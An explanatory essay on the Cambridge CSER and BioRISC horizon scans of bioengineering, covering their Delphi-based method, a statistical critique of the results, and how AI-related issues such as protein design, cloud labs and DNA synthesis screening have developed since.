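# The Cambridge horizon scans of bioengineering and biosecurity: CSER, BioRISC and the issues they flagged

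## What are these horizon scans, and who ran them?

In each of the two Cambridge bioengineering horizon scans, invited experts listed twenty emerging developments in bioengineering that they judged little known but potentially of great consequence for society. Bioengineering applies engineering ideas and techniques to living systems, for example by editing a crop's genome or altering yeast to make a drug. Both lists appeared in the journal *eLife*, the first in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), by Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, and the second in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020), by Kemp, Adam and colleagues. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, led the 2017 scan. The Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge (BioRISC) joined it for the 2020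 scan. Biosecurity is protection against biological harm, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

### What a horizon scan is

The Cambridge method developed in conservation science. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for threats and opportunities that could become significant in the medium to long term but are not yet well recognised in a given field. A danger that the whole field already discusses does not qualify, however grave it is. For this reason, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) left out the recent upheaval in research and conservation funding, which was already happening and widely known.

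Horizon scanners call each candidate development an issue and describe it in a short summary that participants score. Cloud labs, for example, appear in both bioengineering lists. These are automated laboratories where robots run experiments that customers order over the internet. In 2017 Wintle and colleagues discussed them as an information security problem, because somebody might tamper with a digital DNA sequence and so get unwitting researchers to produce a harmful organism. In 2020 Kemp and colleagues noted that a cloud lab may run an experiment without checking its purpose, and that such services lacked suitable biosecurity guidelines. Both scans give a paragraph or two on what is new, what good or harm might follow, and roughly when the issue may start to matter (five to ten years in the 2017 list, under five in the 2020 one), but neither estimates the chance of an attack.

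A forecast gives a probability for a defined event, so the question needs a date and a way of settling it: what is the probability that, by the end of 2030, a government will publicly confirm that a cloud lab made a controlled toxin for a customer? The outcome can later be used to score an answer of 3% against an answer of 30%, but the scan's paragraph can't be scored this way. Wintle and colleagues accept that tools such as trend analysis will probably predict better than their own method when events are precisely defined and there is past data on them. They wanted a looser method, based on structured group judgement, for futures on which no tidy dataset exists.

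Risk assessors start with a danger that somebody has already identified and estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. For cloud labs, they might look at who can place orders with a particular service and what checks its staff make, then estimate the chance of a harmful order getting through and the consequences if it did. People at BioRISC do this kind of work too. St Catharine's College reports that in 2020 two of them, Belinda Gallardo and David Aldridge, took on a formal risk assessment for the European Union of the quagga mussel, an invasive freshwater species that was already known without a horizon scan.

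A research agenda is a list of questions to study. For *80 questions for UK biological security*, Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) asked for questions that a realistic study could answer, with factual answers that did not depend on value judgements. A question about cloud labs in such a list might be "Which checks on customers most reduce the number of harmful orders that cloud labs accept?" An issue can be much vaguer than that and still be included in a horizon scan.

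Horizon scanners look for what could plausibly happen, so they do not treat every issue that fails to materialise as a mistake. Sutherland and colleagues argued in the 2014 scan that an improbable issue still belongs on the list if its effects could be substantial, and Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes the aim as preparedness rather than accuracy. That aim is sensible but forgiving, because no single entry can turn out wrong. Sutherland and colleagues suggested two ways to check a whole series of scans. One is to count how many listed topics became major issues within years or decades, and the other is to see whether scanners miss a smaller share of emerging issues over time. The second test would be more rigorous, but someone would have to record what the lists left out.

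### Expert elicitation and the Delphi technique

The scanners have little data to extrapolate from, so they rely on expert elicitation, which means collecting and combining experts' judgements by a fixed procedure. They use a fixed procedure because, in ordinary meetings, people often defer to a senior person who speaks first, and the group adopts the most confident opinion. The Delphi technique is a form of expert elicitation that tries to prevent this. Participants judge anonymously, see or hear the group's reasons, and judge again. The technique began as a tool for quantitative forecasting, and horizon scanners adapted it.

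The 2014 conservation scan shows how the adapted version worked. Twenty core participants consulted widely (at least 369 people contributed to the ideas) and came up with 81 issues, each described in about 200 words. Every participant scored the issues from 1 to 1,000, where a high score meant that an issue was poorly known and likely to have substantial environmental effects. A low score could mean either that the issue was already well known or that it was obscure but unlikely to have such effects. The organisers turned the scores into ranks, averaged them, and took the best 35 forward, along with four issues that they had accidentally left out of the scoring and four more that participants wanted to reconsider. Two people other than the proposer then researched each of these 43 issues. The group met in Cambridge in September 2013 to discuss the issues one by one, and an issue's proposer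 could not be among the first three to speak about it. Everybody then scored the issues again in private, and the fifteen with the best average ranks made the list.

The bioengineering scans kept this basic structure. Kemp and colleagues call their procedure the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a later form of Delphi in which participants score privately, discuss openly, and then score privately again.

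Both *eLife* papers include the criticism that Delphi passes opinion off as systematic prediction and gives people more confidence in the result than it deserves. Wintle and colleagues concede that its track record is mixed, but reply that it has improved forecasts and group judgements compared with traditional meetings, and they believe the benefit carries over to broader foresight. Kemp and colleagues also cite a review of a long-running Delphi exercise on the health sector, whose participants had been accurate on 14 of 18 issues. This is encouraging evidence about prediction, but a group that predicts well might still choose badly when asked which obscure developments deserve attention. For that second task, the researchers rely more on belief than on tests.

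### From conservation to bioengineering

William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, and a changing panel of colleagues have run a yearly horizon scan for global conservation since 2009. Kemp and colleagues cite that record in support of their bioengineering scan, crediting the conservation scans with identifying microplastics, gene editing for invasive species and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them. In a 2014 review of their first few lists, Sutherland and colleagues also named artificial life and hydraulic fracturing as issues they had identified early.

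The entry in the 2014 scan that matches the gene-editing example is about "self-sustaining genetic systems", meaning genetic changes that spread through a wild population on their own and could suppress an invasive species. Its examples are homing endonuclease genes, which copy themselves using the cell's own DNA repair machinery, and a form of male sterility in plants. The entry does not mention CRISPR, the editing tool that researchers soon took up for the same purpose. The participants met in 2013, and foreseeing the application was probably about as much as one could ask of them.

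Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) made a fuller check in *Ten years on*, tracing each of the fifteen topics from the first conservation scan through the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. Eleven of the fifteen having at least moderate effects looks like a good result, given that scanners had picked topics partly for being obscure. But the scanners were assessing their own list, and the tally leaves out anything important that emerged over those ten years but was not on it.

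Did listing an issue ever change what happened next? Wintle and colleagues are careful not to claim that gene editing against invasive species took off because a scan had mentioned it. They do have cases where people used the results. Antarctic researchers ran a similarly structured exercise, built roadmaps on it, and saw national programmes use the roadmaps to guide investment; the UK's Natural Environment Research Council drew on the conservation scans in its strategic planning. Sutherland and colleagues have a more pointed example in sterile farming, the practice of clearing wildlife and vegetation from around crops for the sake of food hygiene. US regulators putting a food safety law into effect learned of its ecological side effects partly from the 2012 conservation scan. (The support for this includes a personal communication, so it is hard to know how much weight the scan carried.)

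The method reached bioengineering largely through people who already used it. In 2012 very few conservation practitioners had heard of synthetic biology, the branch of bioengineering that designs new biological parts and organisms. In 2013 scientists from the two fields met to discuss what each meant for the other. Bonnie Wintle, later the lead author of the 2017 bioengineering list, joined the conservation exercise soon afterwards. She and Sutherland both co-authored *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* (Ockendon, Broad and colleagues, 2015), which included artificial superintelligence among fifteen issues that conservationists should know about. A year later Wintle was running her own scan at CSER.

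### CSER and BioRISC

CSER studies threats that could cause global catastrophe, such as pandemics and ecological collapse. BioRISC is younger and narrower, and exists to give policymakers usable evidence about biological risks. It launched at the Houses of Parliament on 16 July 2019, with funding from the David and Claudia Harding Foundation, according to St Catharine's College's *Biosecurity*. Horizon scanning is one of several tools its researchers use. St Catharine's College's *BioRISC policy* (2021) lists it separately from research prioritisation, which produces questions, and solution scanning, which produces options for addressing an existing problem.

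BioRISC is narrower than CSER, but it defines biosecurity broadly, to include conservation and environmental protection, naturally occurring threats to the health of people, animals and plants, accidents with novel organisms, and the deliberate use of biology to do harm. The UK government took a similarly broad view in its 2018 strategy, which used the term "biological security". St Catharine's College gives a practical reason for considering these areas together, which is that they may share the same kinds of failure and opportunities to intervene, and action in one can affect another. This breadth also helps explain why a biosecurity group would put its name to a list that includes drought-tolerant crops and replacement organs from pigs as well as the malicious use of neurochemistry.

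The two organisations share people. Sutherland belongs to BioRISC, is the last-named author of both *eLife* papers, and chaired the discussions at the 2019 workshop. Catherine Rhodes, an author of both papers, led CSER while also a senior research associate at BioRISC, according to her University of Cambridge profile. Luke Kemp is first author of the 2020 scan, which lists CSER and BioRISC first among its affiliations. Lalitha Sundaram and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped Rhodes and others recruit its participants. Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues wrote *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* to the UK government on behalf of researchers from both groups. At the time, Sundaram was a research associate at CSER and Ó hÉigeartaigh was its acting director. Rhodes, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Wintle and Sutherland were involved in both scans, so the 2020 list is not an independent check on the 2017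 one.

### The two scans and their stated purpose

Wintle directed the five-month process behind the 2017 list. It included a workshop in Cambridge on 3 November 2016, which CSER organised with Cambridge's Synthetic Biology Strategic Research Initiative and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Hauser-Raspe Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the workshop with grants. In the paper, published on 14 November 2017, Wintle and colleagues suggested repeating the exercise regularly, for instance every two years.

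The next workshop took place on 9 October 2019, when BioRISC was less than three months old, and the paper came out on 29 May 2020. Kemp and colleagues drew on a larger and more international group and defined bioengineering more widely, to include topics such as research funding. The paper mentions the COVID-19 pandemic, but the participants had finished scoring before anyone had heard of the disease. Kemp and colleagues planned further scans every three years.

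Wintle and colleagues intended their list as a digestible summary from which others could start. They describe a single scan as only a first step, which an agency would ideally follow with exercises to work out how to act on the information. Kemp and colleagues intended theirs to help prepare society and to prompt research and discussion among scientists, policymakers and the public. Neither group ranked its twenty issues, because the top scores were too close together and a ranking would have suggested more precision than the method has.

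Wintle and colleagues end by warning that their twenty issues are not exhaustive, and they do not present them as the most important ones. They dropped some candidates for being too broad, too improbable or too far off, though they admit that far-off ideas can make good horizon-scanning issues. They also dropped candidates that bioengineers already discussed widely, such as the extreme risk from a small group of people with malicious intent and increased access to resources. Many readers would expect to find that risk on a biosecurity list, and anyone using this one to set priorities would need to add it.

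## How did the experts choose twenty issues, and what do the numbers show?

Both scans followed the Delphi pattern, and roughly the top-scoring half of the issues went forward for discussion. Kemp and colleagues kept close to the 2017 procedure so that readers could compare the results. But they changed the group's membership and added devil's advocates to propose more speculative issues or argue against the majority.

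| Step | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from the UK and US | 38, from six continents |
| Submissions per person | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| Long list | 70 issues | 83 issues |
| Short list | 34 issues | 41 issues |
| People researching each shortlisted issue | 2–3 "investigators" | at least 2 "cynics" |
| Final list | 20, unranked | 20, unranked |

### From submissions to a short list

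Experts can only compare issues fairly if the issues are about equally broad. Wintle and colleagues warn that a topic as broad as the regulation of bioengineering will usually outscore the narrower issues within it, although it is too familiar and too vague to help anybody make a decision. They therefore sent participants one example at five levels of detail. Dual-use research, which people could use for both benefit and harm, was too broad (level 1). The changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments, which give organisms new or stronger abilities, was about right (level 3). A single symposium about pausing gain-of-function research was too narrow (level 5).

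Participants then gave every issue on the long list a single suitability score of up to 1,000, based on its plausibility, novelty and impact together, and noted whether they had already heard of it. In 2020 they had about three weeks to do this, and could not give two issues the same score. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for three separate scores, but decided that this would burden participants for little benefit and make comparison with 2017 harder. As a result, readers can't tell whether a score of 700 means "very likely but fairly well known" or "startling but doubtful".

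Scoring 83 issues is tiring, and people may judge the eightieth less carefully than the first. Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) used much the same method on 51 issues in *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*. They gave each participant the list in one of four random orders so that fatigue would not always affect the same issues. Neither bioengineering paper describes varying the order.

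Some people spread their marks across the whole scale and others bunch them together. To correct for this, the organisers of both scans turned each mark into a z-score, which is its distance from that participant's own average, measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is a measure of how spread out the participant's marks are):

z = (mark − participant's average) ÷ participant's standard deviation

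Suppose that participant A's scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 200, while participant B's average 300 with a standard deviation of 100. They score two issues as follows.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's mark | 900 (z = 1.5) | 700 (z = 0.5) |
| B's mark | 350 (z = 0.5) | 500 (z = 2.0) |
| Average mark | 625 | 600 |
| Average z-score | 1.0 | 1.25 |

Issue 1 wins on raw marks, because A prefers it by 200 points and B prefers issue 2 by only 150. But A's marks are twice as spread out as B's, so A's preference is one standard deviation and B's is one and a half. Issue 2 therefore wins on z-scores.

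In 2020 the 41 issues with the highest average z-scores went forward. In 2017 the organisers also let participants keep issues that were about to be cut. Participants kept two this way, and the group added one more later.

### The workshop and the final twenty

Before each workshop, the organisers assigned participants to research the shortlisted issues. In 2017 these investigators were generally not experts on the topic and had not proposed it. In 2020 participants called cynics did this research, so that at least three people, counting the proposer, would know each issue well. The 2020 group spent about ten minutes on each of the 41 issues, or almost seven hours in total. The workshops used the same rules on speaking order and private rescoring as the conservation scans.

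The 2017 group made two changes to its top twenty. Participants decided that one issue was an example of another, so they merged the two and added the issue ranked 21st. They also voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they considered outside biological engineering, with a slightly lower-ranked issue. The 2020 group left its top twenty unchanged.

The reviewers for *eLife* asked why the 2020 list had twenty issues, and Kemp and colleagues replied that the workshop had agreed on the number by consensus. The group had noticed a significant difference between the scores of the top 20 and the bottom 20, and a much smaller spread within the top 20. The first observation is weak support for stopping at 20, since the top half of any ranked list scores higher than the bottom half. A clear gap between the 20th and 21st issues would have been a better reason, but Kemp and colleagues do not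 report one.

### How much did the participants agree?

An average can hide disagreement. If half the participants give an issue a z-score of 2 and the other half give it −1, its average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had given it 0.5. Wintle and colleagues checked for this in the first-round scores from 2017 and found agreement that was statistically highly significant but weak, although they called it "substantial".

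They used Kendall's W, which is 0 if the participants' rankings cancel out completely and 1 if everybody puts the issues in the same order. It came to 0.150. They also calculated the correlation between each pair of participants' rankings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order, and the median was 0.112. (They report 210 pairs, which is the number that 21 people make. All 27 participants would have made 351, so six people's scores were apparently not in the analysis.)

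The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵, so this much agreement would almost never occur if everybody had scored at random. That does not mean they agreed a lot, because with enough raters and issues, a significance test will detect even a faint common preference. For 21 people and 70 issues, random scoring would produce a W of about 0.05 on average, and any W above about 0.06 would pass the usual 5% threshold (this calculation is not in the paper).

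Wintle and colleagues add that the participants who do agree "agree quite strongly". The highest correlation between any two people was 0.463, so one person's ranking accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. The correlation was not statistically significant for 162 of the 210 pairs.

The group's ranking can still be useful, because averaging cancels out many individual quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliable an average is from the correlation between individuals, suggests from the 2017 figures that two panels of 21 similar people would produce average rankings with a correlation of about 0.7. This estimate is rough, and Wintle's group did not make it. If it is about right, the first round could separate strong candidates from weak ones fairly well, but a second panel would probably have chosen different issues for many of the places near the cut-off.

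### What changed between the two votes?

Much of the information about the 2020 voting is public because three reviewers asked for it. *eLife* printed nine of their requests with the replies. The reviewers asked for the full list of 83 issues with z-scores, statistics on novelty, a comparison of the workshop group with the original panel, and evidence on whether the devil's advocates had helped. They also asked how much the ranking had changed after discussion, suggesting that large changes might indicate controversy.

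Eleven of the final twenty issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top twenty in the first round. Kemp and colleagues conclude that deliberation shifted participants' perspectives and scores.

They do not compare this with chance. Of the 41 shortlisted issues, 21 had been outside the first-round top twenty. If the second ranking had been unrelated to the first, about 10 of those 21 would have made the final list on average (20 × 21/41), and 11 did. At least four of the 21 would reach the top five by chance almost one time in five.

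These figures don't show that people voted at random after the discussion, since a very persuasive discussion could also produce them. So could small differences between close scores, or the change in who voted, as only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop. Attributing the figures to deliberation would require at least comparing those 25 people's second scores with their first, and preferably also having another group score twice without any discussion. Kemp and colleagues published the anonymised scores from both rounds, so the first comparison may be possible if somebody can match each person's two score-sheets.

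In the first cut, participants dropped about forty issues before anybody had discussed them. They relied on a ranking that, as the reshuffle showed, was a poor predictor of how the surviving issues would do. Some of the rejected issues might have done well too.

#### The devil's advocates

Kemp and colleagues added devil's advocates because most forecasting methods are poor at identifying unlikely events with very large effects. They asked two participants to submit more speculative and transformative issues at the start, and two others to challenge the dominant view at the workshop. The rest of the group did not know who they were.

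The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the short list and four the final list. Kemp's group considers this disproportionately successful, since 38 participants would be expected to produce about one final issue for every two people. But the pair also submitted more issues than most, as the long list had only about two per participant, so it is fairer to compare success rates per issue. Overall, 41 of 83 issues (49%) reached the short list and 20 (24%) the final list, so nine typical issues would have produced about four shortlisted and two final ones. The devil's advocates did better than that, but nine issues picked at random from the long list would do at least as well about 23% of the time for the short list and 14% for the final list. These calculations are not in the paper. Only two people had the role, so they may also simply have been good at finding issues. There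 are no comparable figures for the second pair, whose job was to improve the discussion.

#### How new were the issues?

The novelty figure is the percentage of participants who had already heard of an issue, so a lower figure means a newer one. The average was 70.5% for the 2020 short list and 69% for the final twenty. (One of the published figures is 82.35%, which is 28 out of 34 and can't be any whole number out of 38, so four participants apparently did not answer.)

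The devil's advocates' six shortlisted issues were hardly newer, with an average familiarity of 68%. Kemp and colleagues point out that the average falls to 61% without the two best-known issues, but dropping the two best-known would lower the average of almost any set of six.

About two-thirds of the experts already knew of a typical "emerging" issue. The 2017 organisers required only that issues be relatively unknown outside the field, so specialists could be expected to have heard of some of them. Participants might also have heard of a technology without knowing about the new application that led someone to propose it. To find out whether the lists met the 2017 standard, the organisers would have had to ask outsiders, such as officials or other scientists, the same yes/no question.

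### Does the evidence for Delphi and IDEA apply?

In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Sackman (1974) concluded that the Delphi technique was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged researchers to use more rigorous questionnaires and experiments. He allowed that it might still be useful as an informal way to stimulate thinking. A horizon scan arguably fits that exception, as long as nobody treats the scores as measurements. Leaving the twenty issues unranked also partly avoids false precision, though the cut-off still depends on small differences in score.

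The replies in the two *eLife* papers rest on evidence about forecasting. The best-supported reply is that structured groups do better than ordinary meetings. The 1999 review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* found that Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They beat simple averages of individual judgements in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured methods, so the evidence supports using some structure more strongly than it supports using Delphi in particular.

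A second reply concerns prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a forecast. Kemp and colleagues write in one place that structured approaches have outperformed such markets, and in another that the IDEA protocol has "performed well relative to prediction markets in early studies". The second wording is safer because some of the results behind it were not statistically significant. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which used data from a large, multi-year forecasting competition, found a statistical tie between markets and polls of forecasters working in teams. Small groups of elite forecasters did better than larger, less select groups under both systems, so the choice of forecasters matters a good deal.

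Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, report a success rate close to the 14 out of 18 for the health-sector Delphi. In 1987, fifty professionals judged whether and when 31 developments in their field would occur. Thirty years later, about 80% of their judgments about whether the developments would occur had proved correct, though they tended to expect developments that did not happen. Such success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how likely the developments were. If most of them were likely, somebody who answered "yes" every time would also look accurate.

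IDEA had a more demanding test in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analyse data from it in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Over four years, 150 people using IDEA each answered at least one of 155 questions, usually in groups of about ten. One question was whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. In each of IDEA's two rounds, participants gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the probability.

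The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes/no question it is 2 × (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Most people who changed their answers after discussion moved towards the actual outcome, and people who commented more and shared more material tended to have better scores. But no group answered twice without discussion, and Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that answering a second time might itself explain the improvement.

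Horizon scans can't be checked in this way. Most of the tournament questions had an answer within 12 months, while "suitability" combines three judgements, one of them about effects up to twenty years away.

The 2020 scan also left out part of IDEA, following its sequence of steps but not its way of asking questions. Participants gave one mark with no upper or lower bound, because Kemp and colleagues thought that experts are bad at estimating their own uncertainty and that asking them to do so could encourage overconfidence. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which covers the use of IDEA to judge whether other researchers could replicate published findings, however, lists the same bounds among the protocol's ways of reducing overconfidence.

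Some of the benefits probably do carry over. Even when an issue has no checkable answer, discussion can clarify what it means, and private scoring should protect people from pressure. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, proposes using that method for decisions about scientific papers, which are also judgements of merit. But its evidence is again about prediction, in this case of which findings will replicate. A more relevant test would give two separate panels the same long list and count how many issues both chose. Close agreement would not prove that either panel had chosen well, but poor agreement would be a bad sign.

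### Who was missing?

Everyone on the 2017 panel was based in the UK or US. Wintle and colleagues recommended including people from elsewhere next time, particularly China, because it was at the forefront of bioengineering and some of its research was hard to find from abroad. The panel also had more scholars and innovators than people from industry. It had no policymakers because Wintle and colleagues wanted to keep the group small and focused on exploratory research.

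The recruiters for the 2020 scan wanted about half the panel to be new, and 19 of the 38 members were. The new members were more geographically diverse and included a higher proportion of social scientists. Kemp and colleagues count 13 countries but list 14, and China is not one of them. They acknowledge that most participants still came from developed economies and that industry, communities and policymakers were underrepresented.

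The reviewers had asked how the workshop group differed from the full panel. The balance of disciplines was about the same, and the share of women rose from 45% to 52%. But the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia did not attend, so no African country was represented in the vote that decided the final list.

In 2017, more participants worked on food, agriculture and the environment than on health, yet health dominated the final list. This surprised Wintle and colleagues, who suggest that it may reflect the importance society attaches to health and the money invested in it.

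The reviewers also asked whether the choice of experts explained why the 2020 list differed so much from the 2017 one. Kemp and colleagues gave three likely reasons: a wider definition of bioengineering, new participants, and changes in research and the world. They attributed only two of the twenty issues to the wider definition. They did not try to separate the effect of new participants from that of new science, which would be difficult. The 2017 participants agreed so little with each other that replacing half the panel would probably have produced a noticeably different list even if bioengineering had not changed.

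## Which issues were flagged, what was said about AI, and what came of them?

Both groups sorted their twenty issues into three periods, according to how soon they expected each one to matter.

| Expected to matter in | 2017 list | 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Biofuels from artificial photosynthesis; crops with enhanced photosynthesis; new gene drives (genes that spread through wild populations); human genome editing; growing military research | Outsourcing to cloud labs; crops for changing climates; function-based protein design; philanthropists' influence on research; regulation of DNA databases |
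| 5–10 years | 3D-printed body parts; microbiome therapies; vaccines and drugs grown in plants; illegal drugs from engineered organisms; organisms with an altered genetic code; automated design and testing; biology as an information science; information security of automated labs; the Nagoya Protocol on sharing genetic resources; corporate espionage and biocrime | Agricultural gene drives; neuronal probes; distributed drug-making; engineered viruses that kill bacteria; genomics converging with computing; microbiome engineering in farming; plants that clean soil; edible vaccines from plants; personalised medicine |
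| Over 10 years | New makers of medicines; platform technologies for pandemics; defining biological risk by function instead of species; open ownership of biotechnology; protecting the bioeconomy's infrastructure | Bio-based materials; plants that emit chemical signals; malicious use of neurochemistry; enhanced carbon capture; replacement organs from pigs; governance of cognitive enhancement |

Both lists reflect worries that new treatments would go mainly to people who could pay, that regulators would fall behind, that biology's dependence on computing would create new weaknesses, and that states or criminals would misuse the results. Several subjects also return in a different form, such as replacement organs, which come from 3D printers in 2017 and from gene-edited pigs in 2020. Otherwise the lists differ considerably. Kemp and colleagues point to the wider definition and the new participants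 as reasons, along with changes in research and the world. For example, all the research behind the neuronal probes dated from the previous three years, and climate change had become a much stronger theme.

No entry in either list is about AI as such, but AI bears on six of them, three from each year.

### Software that plans experiments, and labs that run them

Most automated labs in 2017 used robots to repeat procedures that people had done by hand. Wintle and colleagues expected that within five to ten years AI software would design the experiments and analyse the results, while technicians or robots followed its instructions to do the physical work. They expected that biologists would then need less specialist skill, countries with little biotechnology of their own could compete, and regulators would face more submissions and more complicated ones.

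The technical part of this happened on time. In December 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on the language model GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had proposed batches of experiments on making a protein outside living cells, which Ginkgo's automated lab then ran. The model used the results to choose the next batch, and they reported that the cost of making the protein fell by 40%.

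It is less clear that such systems reduce the skill a user needs, since experts set up both of these. Sundaram, a co-author of the 2020 scan, stresses tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and struggle to write down. She thinks the physical side of that work is hard to automate, but that standard procedures, automation and AI-assisted training might gradually make tacit knowledge less of a barrier.

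The 2020 entry on cloud labs is about who gets to use this equipment. Kemp and colleagues liked the prospect of cheaper access for researchers outside the usual institutions, and expected such labs to become increasingly common within five years. They also noted that a lab may not know what an experiment is for, and that gap seems to remain. Most current safeguards apply when a company checks an order for synthetic DNA, but the company learns little from the order about the experiment in which a cloud lab will use the DNA. If an AI model chooses the experiments, even the customer may not know in advance exactly what the lab will run.

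Wintle and colleagues also listed tampering with DNA sequences, sabotage of the databases or equipment behind vaccines and drugs, and the use of DNA to carry a digital attack. Researchers at the University of Washington had just demonstrated the last of these, but only after adding the weakness to the sequencing software themselves. In 2020 a group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev described how malware might alter a scientist's DNA order. Public evidence of real attacks is scarce, so it is too early to count this entry as a successful forecast.

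CSER's *Emerging opportunities and risks associated with biological engineering*, a short brief for policymakers, covers eleven of the 2017 issues, including the information security of automated labs. It omits the entries on automated design and on defining biological risk by function, so officials who read only the brief would not have come across artificial intelligence.

### Protein design and the definition of a dangerous sequence

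A protein's shape largely determines what it does. In 2020, designing one for a chosen task was still slow. Kemp and colleagues cite the example of CAR-T therapy, which directs a patient's immune cells against a tumour and took decades to refine. But machine learning was getting much better at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and they thought this, with other advances, could revolutionise protein design. They hoped for catalysts for any organic reaction and drugs that act only on malfunctioning tissue. They also warned that people might design agents more lethal or more specific than existing ones, or find simpler ways to make natural toxins.

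This is probably the best-timed entry in either list. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy in an international test of structure prediction in late 2020, six months after the scan appeared. In 2024 two of its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who won his half for designing new proteins by computer. The most ambitious part of the entry hasn't been achieved yet, because chemists still can't get a catalyst made to order for every reaction they want.

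The misuse warning has also held up. Sundaram cites a March 2025 report in which the US National Academies judged that current or near-term AI tools could design harmful biomolecules such as toxins, but could not modify a pathogen or create a new virus. Part of that assessment needed qualifying by September 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked. These viruses do not infect people, and designing one that does would be harder. Still, by August 2026 Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* had identified several places where the risk could be reduced, from the AI models themselves to outbreak surveillance.

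Better design tools make one of the 2017 issues, how to regulate dangerous organisms, more pressing. Governments control these organisms mainly through lists of species and strains, and Wintle and colleagues pointed out that a virus with parts from several related viruses does not fit neatly into such a list. A species can also be too broad a category. Most strains of *Bacillus cereus* are harmless, but the discovery of toxic ones led US officials to rewrite their rules. Because an agent's danger depends on what it can do, Wintle's group suggested adding descriptions of harmful traits to the lists. They expected this issue to take more than ten years to matter.

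Companies that make DNA to order now face the problem daily. They compare each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are still classified mainly by the organism they came from, according to *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026). Screening can therefore flag a harmless gene from a listed organism and miss a hazardous sequence unlike anything in the database. AI makes such misses more likely, because a newly designed protein need not resemble a natural one.

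Screening by function requires a definition that companies can apply. *ADAPT* (2026) argues that governments have failed to write enforceable rules that go beyond species because no such definition exists. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026) reports some progress. Researchers ran four screening systems on 1.1 million test sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives, common laboratory organisms and synthetic constructs. The systems already agreed on more than 80% of the sequences. Reviewers then worked out rules for viruses that could cause human pandemics, controlled toxins and some types of low-risk gene, which should make companies more consistent. Agreement between the systems is weaker evidence that they classify AI-designed sequences correctly, since four systems that rely on similarity to known threats could all miss the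 same unfamiliar one.

US policy moved towards screening DNA sequences by function, then stalled. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, summarises its voluntary guidance in *synthetic nucleic acid screening*. The guidance covers every sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated organism. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026), a 2024 White House framework would have required companies selling DNA to federally funded researchers to look for such sequences from 13 October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and in September 2026 ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still described the replacement as forthcoming. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) reports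 growing political support for binding rules. The estimate of "over ten years" for this issue may prove about right.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. The tool, still a proof of concept, watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function, which could help a DNA company recognise where a design came from. However, somebody with bad intentions could use a design tool that adds no watermark.

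### Genomes as data

The 2020 entry on human genomics and computing loosely groups cloud storage, blockchain and machine learning, so it is hard to say whether it came true as a whole, though the machine-learning part did. In June 2025, for example, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGenome, which predicts how changing a single letter of DNA affects gene activity. Kemp and colleagues also hoped that blockchain or "secret sharing", which splits sensitive information across several servers, might solve some of the privacy problems that computing creates.

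In 2023 hackers obtained data on 6.9 million customers of the consumer genetic testing company 23andMe, mostly by reusing passwords stolen from other websites. That method has no connection to genomics, but the 2017 group had noted that such a leak is worse for genetic data because people can't easily change their DNA as they can a PIN. When the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the genetic data of about 15 million people became an asset for sale, and a non-profit led by one of 23andMe's founders bought it that summer.

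### What the lists left out

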